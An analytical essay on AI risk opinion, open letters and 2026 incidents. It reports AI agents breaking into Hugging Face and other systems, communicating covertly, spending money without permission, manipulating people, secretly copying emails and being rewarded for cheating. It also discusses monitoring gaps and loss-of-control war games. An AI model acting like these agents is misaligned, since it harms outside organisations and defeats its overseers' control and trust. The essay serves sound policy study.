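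Researchers also differ in how well they know the arguments about AI risk. One of these is "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would all have reason to seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 41% of those less familiar with the term expected future AI systems to be tools without goals of their own, compared with 29% of those who knew it better. This correlation does not show that learning the argument changes minds, since people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it.

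### What people think others believe

Pluralistic ignorance is one explanation of the smoke-filled room experiment. If it also applied to AI risk, people would be more worried than they believed others to be. A poll could test this by asking respondents whether they are worried and then what share of the population they think is worried. Few studies of AI have done anything similar.

It is uncertain whether people overestimate or underestimate how much others worry about extinction risk from AI. The closest recent study, *Underestimation of Others' Attitudes Toward AI* (2026), used a survey of 309 people and three laboratory experiments with about 250 people each. It found that people consistently underestimated how positive others were about AI, which made them less willing to use it themselves. However, attitudes to using AI are different from beliefs about catastrophe, and a person can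 like a chatbot while fearing what its successors might do. By contrast, *Actual and Perceived Concern for Future Generations* (2026) found that Americans underestimate how much their society cares about future generations.

More is known about researchers in natural language processing, the field that produced today's chatbots. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022) surveyed their opinions and asked them to predict how many colleagues shared them. They expected 47% to agree that existing techniques, given enough data and computing power, could solve practically any important problem in the field, but only 17% did. Their predictions about AGI were much more accurate. They expected a nearly even split on whether it should be an important concern for the field, and 58% said it should. Researchers thus already knew that their colleagues disagreed about AGI, and the report pointed out that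 publishing the result showed them that their colleagues knew this too.

In the same survey, 36% of respondents thought it plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The survey predates ChatGPT, so it is a poor guide to what researchers think now, but others could reuse its method.

Knowing that others are worried about AI may still not persuade someone that there is a danger if they think the worry comes from confusion. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, about 55% of 671 researchers attributed people's concerns about future risks from AI largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research.

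There seems to be no comparable study of legislators. This is a serious gap because a member of parliament who wrongly believes her colleagues are indifferent may never propose a law that most of them would support.

### Open letters

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and hundreds of others. According to the accompanying text, one purpose of the statement was to create common knowledge of how many experts took the most severe risks seriously. Because it was only one sentence long, people who agreed on little else could sign it.

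Some governments responded to the statement. The British government announced the Bletchley summit about a week later, though the summit may already have been in preparation. That September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the statement to the European Parliament. The statement gave officials something to cite besides their own judgement, much as Grace says a fire alarm does. It proposed no particular measure, and the companies whose heads had signed it continued to build more capable models.

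The superintelligence statement of October 2025 was more specific. The Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, called for a ban on developing AI that would surpass humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, until scientists broadly agreed that it could be safe and the public strongly supported it. Hinton and Bengio signed again, alongside people who rarely appear on the same list, including Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, who had served in Democratic administrations. Politicians in each party can see from this mix that supporting a ban need not mean joining the other side. The heads of the leading AI companies were not among the signatories at its launch.

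The following September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. Sanders and Bannon then headlined the same forum in Washington, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. The statement may have helped make such an alliance respectable, but much else had happened by then, including the first serious AI incidents of 2026.

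In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". On Granovetter's model, an employee who would never have been among the first ten to sign might have felt safe signing after a thousand others had. Executives could also see from the list that the concern extended well beyond a few dissidents, and staff at each company could see that people at rival companies shared it. Within two months, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were publicly using almost the same words as the letter's title.

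### Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. In a social media post, he accused AI companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". An opinion article on the progressive news site Common Dreams says the post received 153 million views in 36 hours. Not every view means that someone read the post, but anyone in the industry could safely assume that colleagues had seen it.

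Two Anthropic researchers soon added their own statements. Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at over 10%. Samuel Marks, who works on safety, wrote that more senior employees of AI companies tended to be more concerned. He offered no data, so readers had to rely on his impression.

A few days later Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. One of his worries was that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He addressed the essay to rivals and governments as much as to the public, because the pace he wanted required their cooperation.

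The rivals also replied publicly. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to match Amodei's commitment to give independent evaluators access similar to employees'. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the essay pointed to the right path. Altman's reply was the most useful because it included a promise that outsiders can check, while the others only expressed approval.

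The effect of these events on public opinion is less clear. Politico's poll began the day after the essay appeared, so it may have caught a brief peak. Quinnipiac found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. However, people could have become more worried about extinction without changing their answer to a question about daily life.

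*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives more direct evidence that a public discussion can change minds. After a talk and two-sided conversation at Harvard, the audience's median estimate of the risk from AI that developed unimpeded rose from 50% to 70%. Those who had known least about the subject changed their views most. However, people who attend such an event are already unusually interested in the subject. The reported results also cover only attendees' own beliefs, not whether they had learned what the rest of the audience thought.

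Messages about extinction may also be a poor way to win active support. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a message test with 1,063 people, found that existential risk had the least potential to mobilise people in every demographic group. Risks to jobs and children had the most. A law that needs broad public support might therefore depend on more immediate concerns, though a warning about extinction might be enough to alert a few rival companies.

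### Who knew that others were worried

By mid-September 2026, Amodei, Altman, Musk and Hassabis could each cite the others' public support for a slower pace. It was close to common knowledge among the four that all of them said the danger was serious. It was less clear whether each would slow down if the others did, and several other heads of AI companies were less supportive. *Politico*, an article in the Russian business daily Kommersant, points out that a joint agreement to slow development might look like collusion under American antitrust law. That risk could deter companies from arranging an agreement even if they all know they want one.

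Concern among other insiders was less visible. The Cato article describes The Curve, an October conference in the San Francisco Bay Area where employees of AI companies discussed the dangers of their own models. Most attendees seemed to agree that they had not seen enough evidence that companies could stop AI agents from escaping test environments. The conference was held under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not say who said it. The discussion could create common knowledge among those present, but a minister reading about it later would not know which companies had admitted the problem.

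Governments had openly disagreed. Von der Leyen supported the calls for caution and invited the leading companies to talks. President Trump answered that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Joint action became less likely because each government knew where the other stood. Their voters may disagree less. According to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, a Romanian report on the Politico poll, majorities in several countries would accept falling behind in AI if that meant developing it more safely. But almost half of Trump's voters wanted the United States to keep its lead even at some risk.

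Members of Congress had introduced several bills on advanced AI by then. More than 100 Democrats asked the Speaker of the House to cancel the recess before the midterm elections so that members could work on safeguards, but he sent them home to campaign. Common Dreams expected no legislation before the new Congress met in January 2027.

### Fear, profit and panic

Trump has called the warnings a "hoax". A more careful objection is that public fear is weak evidence of danger. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* treats Politico's results as a sign of how deeply people dislike AI and warns against taking majority opinion as a guide to reality. That warning is reasonable, since few respondents can judge the technical arguments themselves. Polls still help predict which measures voters would accept.

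Some critics offer cultural or psychological explanations for fear of AI. *Why They Disagree* (2025) describes arguments from both sides, including the claim that a century of fiction about robots has taught audiences to expect a takeover. One speaker attributes talk of extinction to the status anxiety of prominent men used to being the cleverest people around. Others argue that people become complacent when they have seen no catastrophe. These explanations could all be true of some people, but they don't establish how dangerous AI is.

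Others suspect a commercial motive. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to achieve regulatory capture, in which a company shapes rules to suit itself. A large developer can afford safety tests that might bankrupt a small competitor, and warning that a model is dangerously powerful also advertises its power. Many Americans would find the accusation plausible, since 74% told Quinnipiac that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

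The suspicion fits some warnings better than others. Coxon gave up his job to give his warning, so a plan to help Anthropic profit is a poor explanation for it. Amodei's essay could have served both safety and his company's interests, because a slowdown that bound everyone would also restrain Anthropic's rivals. Readers can judge his proposal without settling his motives by asking whether independent evaluators confirm the danger and whether Anthropic accepts limits that cost it money.

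The Cato article argues instead that panic is already shaping policy and could lead officials to claim emergency powers before there is an emergency. Its example is JB Pritzker, the governor of Illinois, who said that people should listen when experts and industry leaders sound the alarm. But Pritzker was citing the experts, not the polls, so his remark is better evidence that insiders' public statements influence politicians than that public fear does. Under Cato's proposed safeguard, a technical body independent of the company involved would have to verify the danger before a governor could use emergency powers, so neither public anxiety nor a company's own warning would be enough.

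## AI incidents of 2026 and the responses to them

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision, using tools such as a web browser. Nobody had told these agents to attack another company. OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot" for itself and the world. Dozens more incidents became known over the next four months.

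Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told a conference in November that "significant loss of control events" were already happening, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. The breach was a warning shot rather than a loss of control in the strict sense, since OpenAI began stopping the agents on the day it noticed them. It also tested how quickly such a warning reaches the people who need it.

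### Warning signs inside OpenAI

The first signs appeared two months before the breach. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents in a training run began leaving messages for one another in May, although they were supposed to work separately. By 26 May some had also reached the internet without permission. An OpenAI team noticed both problems in late May.

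On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced it to agents using their improvised message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the staff on call decided the test could continue. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. A security team repaired the affected service, and testing resumed. The repair happened to erase the message board, which the leaders of the response did not know existed.

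Several groups of OpenAI employees had seen part of the problem, but the people who could have stopped the tests did not know all of it. OpenAI was in much the same position as two ministries that hold the same report without telling each other. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that OpenAI later admitted that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

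The breach began on 11 July and lasted about two and a half days. Hugging Face announced it on 16 July, before OpenAI had noticed anything. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI to investigate, and the next day it linked the attack to its own agents. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *What Happened*, adds that OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and only then learned that the attackers had used them. OpenAI made its role public on 21 July.

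Detailed accounts followed on 26 August. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes a 37-page report by OpenAI and a 91-page analysis by METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations.

These reports missed some earlier activity. In September Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found that OpenAI's agents had hijacked two Hugging Face accounts and probed the company's network as early as 13 May. OpenAI had already disclosed part of this. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, researchers saw no evidence that the agents got into the network then, but Wiedermann-Moeller thought that catching them in May could have prevented the July breach.

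### How long each warning took

The table compares the breach with other incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Incident | Happened | Developer knew | Those affected knew | Public knew | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-ins during Anthropic's tests (first three disclosed) | From April | By 30 July | — | 30 July | Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations |
| OpenAI agents probe Hugging Face | 13 May | Partly by 26 August | September | Partly on 26 August, more in September | OpenAI privately notified Hugging Face |
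| OpenAI agents enter an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | By 10 September | 10 September | By 16 November | California cited attacks on Australian government sites in a lawsuit |
| OpenAI model spends from a cryptocurrency wallet without permission | 26 June | September | — | Mid-October | OpenAI tightened its controls and monitoring |
| OpenAI agents breach Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | By 16 July | 16 July, OpenAI's role on 21 July | Training delays, state investigations, a lawsuit |
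| OpenAI model gains limited internet access | 20 September | 20 September | — | By 25 September | OpenAI paused training for 11 days |

The delays varied greatly.

| From | To | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI team notices agents on the internet | Hugging Face breach begins | About 6 weeks |
| Staff decide that the test can continue | Hugging Face breach begins | 14 days |
| Breach begins | Hugging Face tells the public | 5 days |
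| Breach begins | OpenAI identifies its own agents | 9 days |
| OpenAI identifies its own agents | OpenAI tells the public | 1 day |
| Breach begins | Full reports | 46 days |
| Agents enter the Medicare portal | Australian government learns of it | 84 days |
| Model spends from the wallet | Public learns of it | About 110 days |

In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI took nine days to realise what its agents had done and only one more to announce it. A rule requiring companies to report incidents within a day would have changed little, because the company did not know it had anything to report. Better monitoring, and a rule about whom employees must tell about a suspected incident, could have saved much more time.

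The breach was also unusually easy to discover because the victim was a technology company that investigated it and told the public. Smaller organisations may never notice an intrusion. OpenAI acknowledged some other incidents only after outsiders reported them. Researchers have linked OpenAI's agents to activity on a dormant German wiki and on RubyGems, a library of free software.

OpenAI began publishing incident reports under a new disclosure framework in September (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). A month later the list had 19 entries (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). Most of the incidents had happened in May or June but came to light months later. In one of the most serious, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had refused it access. The agent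 repeatedly questioned in its written reasoning whether this was ethical, but went ahead.

OpenAI found and published the newest entry, dated 6 October, within ten days. This may reflect progress, as OpenAI had extended its monitoring to cover more training and testing, but the list includes only incidents that had already been found. If every incident still took four months to discover, a list published in mid-October would contain nothing from after mid-June. Any recent entry is therefore one that somebody caught quickly, so the average delay for recent incidents will look shorter than it is.

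Many of the affected organisations also know only about their own case. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that by 23 October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. According to the Russian business outlet Inc. Russia, California claims that most such cases had not been public before. An organisation warned by confidential letter may not learn how widespread the problem is.

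### Why the number of incidents can mislead

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face breach "only one of 80 known incidents", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. How alarming that number is depends partly on how many separate causes the incidents had.

Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July and September in which a model under test was mistakenly connected to the real internet. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 read a stranger's personal information after its attempts to abort failed. Opus 4.7 mistook a real business for its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts before stopping, and Mythos 5 published malicious software that real systems installed.

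AI Incident Database's *AI agent system developers* links the research model's case to an evaluation Anthropic ran with a contractor, Irregular. If the same contractor made the same mistake in several tests, the break-ins would be weak evidence that test environments across the industry are unsafe, but they would still be evidence about the models, which behaved differently once they were online. The research model stopped when it recognised that its target was real.

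Suppose someone puts the chance of an industry-wide problem at 10%, and thinks a break-in is three times as likely if the problem exists. Four independent break-ins would raise that estimate to 90%. If all four had the same cause, they would count as a single piece of evidence and raise it only to 25%.

Many of OpenAI's incidents happened within two months, during the training and testing of related models, so they are not independent. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating, which could explain a series of similar incidents. Evidence from other companies is therefore more useful than another incident on OpenAI's list. Meta also disclosed that its models had hacked real systems during testing. In August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that models from Anthropic and OpenAI had tried to manipulate people to get results. It recorded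 19 such actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5.

Industry-wide counts have a different weakness, because they can rise without incidents becoming more common. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British organisation that tracks reported incidents, counted 11.3 a day in the 30 days to 7 August, compared with an earlier peak of 10.5 a day in March. If both figures cover 30 days, the totals are about 339 and 315, and chance could easily produce that difference of 24. The publicity about Hugging Face had probably also made people more likely to look for and report incidents.

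### Pauses and restarts

The companies responded first. OpenAI locked away the model that had led the attack, delayed some training and tightened its security. In August Sam Altman told the journalist Alex Heath that training for Astra, OpenAI's next major model, had stopped for two weeks and that a larger training run was still on hold. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying, "I think it is a good time to slow down." At the end of the month Anthropic announced that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

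OpenAI's second pause came after a research model gained limited internet access in September. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and set teams of agents to look for ways out of their test environments. The agents found several previously unknown weaknesses, which OpenAI fixed. It restarted training after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

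A pause can reassure rivals only if they can tell when it ends. OpenAI ended its pause on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October. For those 22 days, twice the length of the pause, a rival relying on public information would have thought OpenAI was still paused. Delays like this make mutual restraint harder in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because a company that had paused to match OpenAI would have been falling behind without knowing it.

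The pauses show that companies will sometimes stop without waiting for their rivals, but they are weak evidence that companies would accept a slowdown long enough to change who leads. A company that has lost control of its own test environment has good commercial and legal reasons to repair it, and a two-week delay sets it back far less than an open-ended one would. OpenAI released a more capable model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November (Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).

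In April, before any of these incidents became public, Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities. A company can act on its own test results without waiting for an accident.

### Voluntary promises and a lawsuit

The US government relied mainly on cooperation. An order set up voluntary government reviews of new models before release. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal safety controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but nobody can enforce the accord in court.

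The accord may still have influenced what companies did. In November OpenAI agreed to give four outside organisations (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) extensive access to its models and research systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that the assessments support its commitments under the accord. But Altman had already promised such access in September, in his reply to Dario Amodei's call for slower development, so OpenAI might have done the same without the accord.

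The evaluators are not fully independent. Inc. Russia reports that Apollo is allowed to examine only models and training periods agreed in advance, and that OpenAI can withhold material to protect security or intellectual property. An earlier pilot review by METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed the ones affecting its main safeguards, but the reviewers had not checked the fixes. If evaluators can choose what to examine and publish what they find, they can give rivals and governments much better evidence than a company's own assurances.

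State governments have been more forceful. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August. A group of 15 states demanded more information about the breach (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). California sued OpenAI on 16 November, almost four months after the company admitted its role.

California has sued OpenAI, accusing it of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's unfair competition law. Experimental agents are alleged to have escaped more than 80 times (Katz, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*). California Attorney General Rob Bonta said that OpenAI had not given his office all the details it requested, according to the Bulgarian report *Калифорния съди OpenAI*. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major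 AI company had identified.

The possible fines in California's lawsuit against OpenAI are small. *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026) reports a civil penalty of $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $200,000, which is trivial for a company that pays for frontier training runs. The court could count violations differently, but the state's request for an order requiring safer development and testing is more important. Such an order would bind only OpenAI, and its rivals could continue as before unless they expected to be sued next.

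Congress had not passed a comprehensive law in response when voters elected a new Congress on 3 November. The new members take office in January 2027, about half a year after the breach.

### Did the breach work as a warning shot?

An alarming event changes what people do only if it comes early enough, attracts attention, and is sudden and surprising enough to make them reconsider. They must also recognise that AI caused it and respond by wanting more caution rather than more AI. Finally, somebody needs to have a suitable measure ready.

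| Condition | The Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|
| Early enough | Yes, since OpenAI could still stop the agents |
| Widely noticed | Yes, around the world |
| Sudden | Yes, it took less than three days |
| Surprising | To many people, though experts had long predicted something similar |
| Recognisably caused by AI | Yes, from 21 July |
| More caution about AI | Partly |
| Measures ready | Few |

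The breach meets the first five conditions well. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said it felt "very weird and unprecedented". It also did little lasting damage, so governments could think about prevention without also handling a disaster. A severe pandemic that someone created with AI's help would attract far more attention, but it could leave officials no time for AI policy, and they might never learn that AI was involved.

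The last two conditions are more doubtful. OpenAI concluded that it needed stronger safeguards and should slow the growth of its models' abilities "when needed". It also decided to spend much more computing power on AI systems that monitor other AI systems. That may be a sensible precaution, but it means OpenAI responded to the accident partly by using more AI. Governments had not agreed on any measure that would take effect after such a breach, so the response depended on what companies offered and on laws written for other purposes.

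### Reasons not to wait for a wake-up call

In *Against Wake-Up Calls*, Leicht argues that people who expect a shock to make their favourite AI policy possible are taking a considerable risk. One of his reasons is that near-misses attract little political attention. If testers catch a dangerous model before release, the case may be useful in a presentation, but it will rarely make national headlines.

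The record of 2026 supports this only in part. An early sign came in December 2025, when researchers working on ROME, an AI agent from the Chinese company Alibaba, reported that it had tried to mine cryptocurrency without permission. In May, OpenAI's own employees saw agents reach the internet and did not stop the tests. The Hugging Face breach caused little lasting harm, but it brought subpoenas, pauses and worldwide coverage, perhaps because the victim was a real company outside the laboratory.

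Leicht also expects people to discover AI's role in a disaster too late. Investigators of a cyberattack will first ask who did it and how to restore services, and may learn only much later that AI made it possible. By then politicians may have lost interest. The Australian government did not learn about the Medicare portal for 84 days, which fits this prediction well. The public learned of AI's role in the Hugging Face breach within ten days, but OpenAI had records of its agents' actions and chose to publish its role. Criminals who use AI will try to hide their records, so his concern is still reasonable for deliberate attacks.

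Leicht also worries that the first big shock may concern the wrong problem. Politicians will respond by taking positions and passing laws, and may then be harder to persuade when a more important danger appears. He compares this with the Maginot Line, the fortifications France built along its German border in the 1930s, which the German army went around in 1940. Much of what OpenAI has changed since July, such as blocking the live internet during training and tests, is designed to prevent a repeat of the same accident. These changes would help less against a model that behaved well in every test and caused harm after release.

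There is less evidence that people stop responding after the first shock. OpenAI's September incident was much smaller than the July breach but led to a broader pause within a day, which suggests that the first incident made the company quicker to react to the second. But Leicht is mainly concerned with politicians, and a few months is too short to tell whether their positions have hardened.

### The "collective shrug"

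In August 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wrote *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It lists AI models that had cheated, lied to their developers or tried to escape in laboratory tests. They write that some people around 2010 had expected the world to take notice if AI ever did such things, but the actual response was "more or less, a collective shrug".

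The essay gives several reasons. The incidents happened in artificial settings, and only some of the time, so sceptics could dismiss them. Developers have an incentive to play down alarming evidence, even to themselves. Each escape attempt is only slightly worse than the last, so the attempts no longer seem like news. A disaster bad enough to frighten everyone would also have to come from a fairly weak AI, since people would not get a second chance after one caused by a superintelligent AI. AI companies could then argue that the answer was to build smarter systems.

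In response to the AI incidents of 2026, AI companies interrupted their most valuable training and gave outside evaluators access, and states opened investigations. *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (Business Standard, 2026) reports that several large and mid-sized banks limited what their own agents could do and set up teams to look for similar weaknesses, although no bank had suffered such an incident. This supports the view that concrete events can bring action where arguments alone had not.

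However, each bank can protect its own systems without help, much as companies could repair their own computers before 2000. The measures that Yudkowsky and Soares want would work only if all the leading developers and their governments took part. The record on such measures fits their argument better. The US measures that applied across the industry were voluntary, the pauses lasted weeks, and the companies went on to build more capable models. In September the leaders of Finland and Norway proposed mandatory testing and a ban on selling models that fail, but their proposal was not binding.

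A warning shot can still give a large push to a plan that powerful people have already prepared, whether or not the plan suits the event. The essay notes that the United States invaded Iraq after the attacks of September 2001, which Iraq had not carried out, because some officials already wanted to remove its government. Leicht also recommends building alliances and better ways to trace harm back to AI. Both imply that the work done before an incident matters more than the incident's size.

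Tan argues that a warning shot would not slow a race by itself, which is another explanation for the limited response. The events of 2026 are consistent with this argument, but they also fit the simpler explanation that governments need more than a few months to agree on anything difficult.

### What one year cannot show

The Hugging Face breach may not explain all of the responses that followed it. OpenAI attributed its stronger safeguards to the breach and, separately, to the abilities of its new Astra model. The AI employees' open letter also dated from July, Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay followed in September, and an election was approaching. The White House accord could have resulted from any or all of these.

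The effect of the breach is hard to measure because there is no similar year without it for comparison. OpenAI continued its tests after the private warnings of May and June and stopped them in July. Publicity may explain the change, but so may the fact that the July breach was far more serious. Comparing OpenAI with rivals that had no breach would not work either, because they read the same news and changed their own precautions.

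Comparisons between incidents could become more useful as more incidents are recorded. If companies published every serious incident, including those that harmed nobody, researchers could check whether responses to similar incidents differed depending on who found them and how quickly the public knew. Such a record would need reports like OpenAI's of 18 November, which described an agent that wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing emails to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them.

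A count of responses also doesn't show whether they worked. If no comparable breach is detected in 2027, better security may have prevented one, or agents may have become better at avoiding detection. Independent evaluators could help separate these explanations by planting harmless violations in a company's systems and recording how many its monitors catch. A year without a detected breach would be fairly reassuring if the monitors caught 19 out of 20 planted violations, but if they caught only five, it would be weak evidence of what the agents had done.

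## Crisis exercises and war games

Governments and companies can use exercises to look for gaps in their plans before a real AI emergency. In a tabletop exercise, participants play officials or executives and talk through an invented crisis. A war game usually adds opposing sides whose moves affect each other, although many organisers use the two terms interchangeably.

### How a tabletop exercise works

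Organisers begin by deciding what they want to test. Hurley's *How to get your tabletop exercise started* describes a consultant who asks every client why they want an exercise. A useful answer is a suspected weakness, such as the lack of a plan for communicating in a crisis. The organisers then write a scenario around that weakness, assign roles and decide how to judge the result, for instance by how quickly the players respond and whether they alert the right people.

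A facilitator opens the exercise by describing how the crisis starts and asking the players what they would do. At set points the facilitator adds new information. Some of it changes the crisis, and some only makes it harder to manage, such as the head of IT getting stuck in a lift. The players have to decide within a time limit, using whatever facts they have. Afterwards they review their decisions, and the organisers write up the problems in an after-action report. A security researcher told Hurley that if nobody set a clear aim at the start, the participants are only playing "infosec Dungeons and Dragons".

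### The main series of AI exercises

RAND, an American research organisation, runs a series of games called "Day After AGI". Each session lasts two hours, usually has ten to 16 players and requires no preparation. Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 sessions by October 2025, covering nine scenarios and totalling more than 1,400 player hours. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number of sessions in the hundreds.

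Players in very different crises wanted better ways to check what AI systems could do. In Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, China announces a $200 billion effort to reach AGI within a year, while an American company says it has already succeeded and asks the US government for help. Across six sessions, players looked for a credible way to verify such claims. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios*, which covers 26 games about economic disruption, recommends that governments learn to evaluate advanced models themselves instead of relying on developers' reports.

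*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten sessions of an exercise in which an AI-designed virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, and several states and armed groups race to obtain similar weapons. The 119 participants gave the highest priority to biological surveillance that would detect an outbreak sooner.

Unclear responsibilities were a bigger problem in RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games*. Over seven games, China used disinformation to exploit American anger about AI, then attacked AI infrastructure. Players took too long to work out who was behind events that looked like a mix of protest and foreign interference. State and local officials might be the first to face such a campaign, but they had no clear channel to federal agencies. The United States and its allies also lacked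 a way to identify the attacker jointly.

RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* draws on another 26 games, and RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the European Games* draws on 17. Adding all these numbers could count some sessions twice, because at least one scenario appears in both the economic and the loss-of-control reports.

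Intelligence Rising is an older game about competition to develop advanced AI. It began in 2018 as a free-form exercise and became a more structured tabletop game the next year. According to the *Intelligence Rising* page of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, players act as elected officials, their AI advisers and technology executives. Facilitators later published an analysis of 43 games they had overseen over four years. They found that races to develop AI were destabilising, that avoiding catastrophe depended heavily on international cooperation, and that companies' interests were hard to reconcile with those of their governments. However, the game is designed to let players experience the tensions of a highly competitive industry, so players could be expected to race.

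The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used about 25 exercises and feedback from more than 100 people to inform AI 2027, its detailed story of how AI might develop. The exercises could suggest events that the writers might have missed, but they could not establish how likely those events were.

Government exercises have concentrated on cyberattacks. In 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held two exercises with companies on AI security incidents. Members of two House of Representatives committees and their staff have rehearsed a Taiwan crisis set in 2027, according to SC Media's *Lawmakers simulate AI-backed cyberattack*. In the scenario, suspected Chinese attackers used AI to disrupt ports, railways and airports, and the players had to choose which networks to defend first, work with the private companies that ran them and judge the risk of escalation.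 In Canada, the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister, co-hosted a full-day exercise on AI and national security in spring 2025. The resulting report, *AI National Security Scenarios* from the Canadian think tank CIGI, urges governments to start assessing the most difficult scenarios immediately.

### RAND's Robot Insurgency, step by step

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions about a loss of control. The players act as members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level officials who advise the US president in a crisis, and the facilitator plays the national security adviser.

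The scenario begins with a cyberattack on self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems. The attack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and intelligence agencies report similar attacks around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible. After an expert briefs the players and answers their questions, the players discuss what the president should do.

All four groups argued about who had done it, because the best response to one attacker could be disastrous against another.

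| Suspected attacker | Response that players favoured | Relations with China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and prepare to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, such as around Taiwan | Confrontation |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Cooperation desirable |
| An AI system outside anyone's control | Lock down networks quickly to stop it spreading | Cooperation essential |

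If the committee thought there was a 50% chance that China was responsible, mobilising against China would be as likely as not to be a mistake, while waiting for certainty would give any other attacker more time. Players therefore looked for measures that would help no matter who was responsible. These included protecting military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised and planning how to disable dangerous robots.

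Every group wanted to switch off the systems most at risk, but the players did not know which systems these were or whether a coordinated shutdown was possible. The government would need help from the private companies that own most of the equipment, and players were unsure how it would organise a shutdown with them. Many of the robots might also come from foreign manufacturers. Some players suggested building physical off switches into such machines, which raised concerns about security and civil rights.

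After a week passes in the scenario, the players learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and started taking over factories. They do not communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

In every group, players now said that they needed to work with China, and that a confidential channel set up beforehand would have helped. If they had mobilised against China in the first week, Chinese officials would have had good reason to distrust a sudden request for help in the second week. One group also realised that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and internet networks needed to send such a request.

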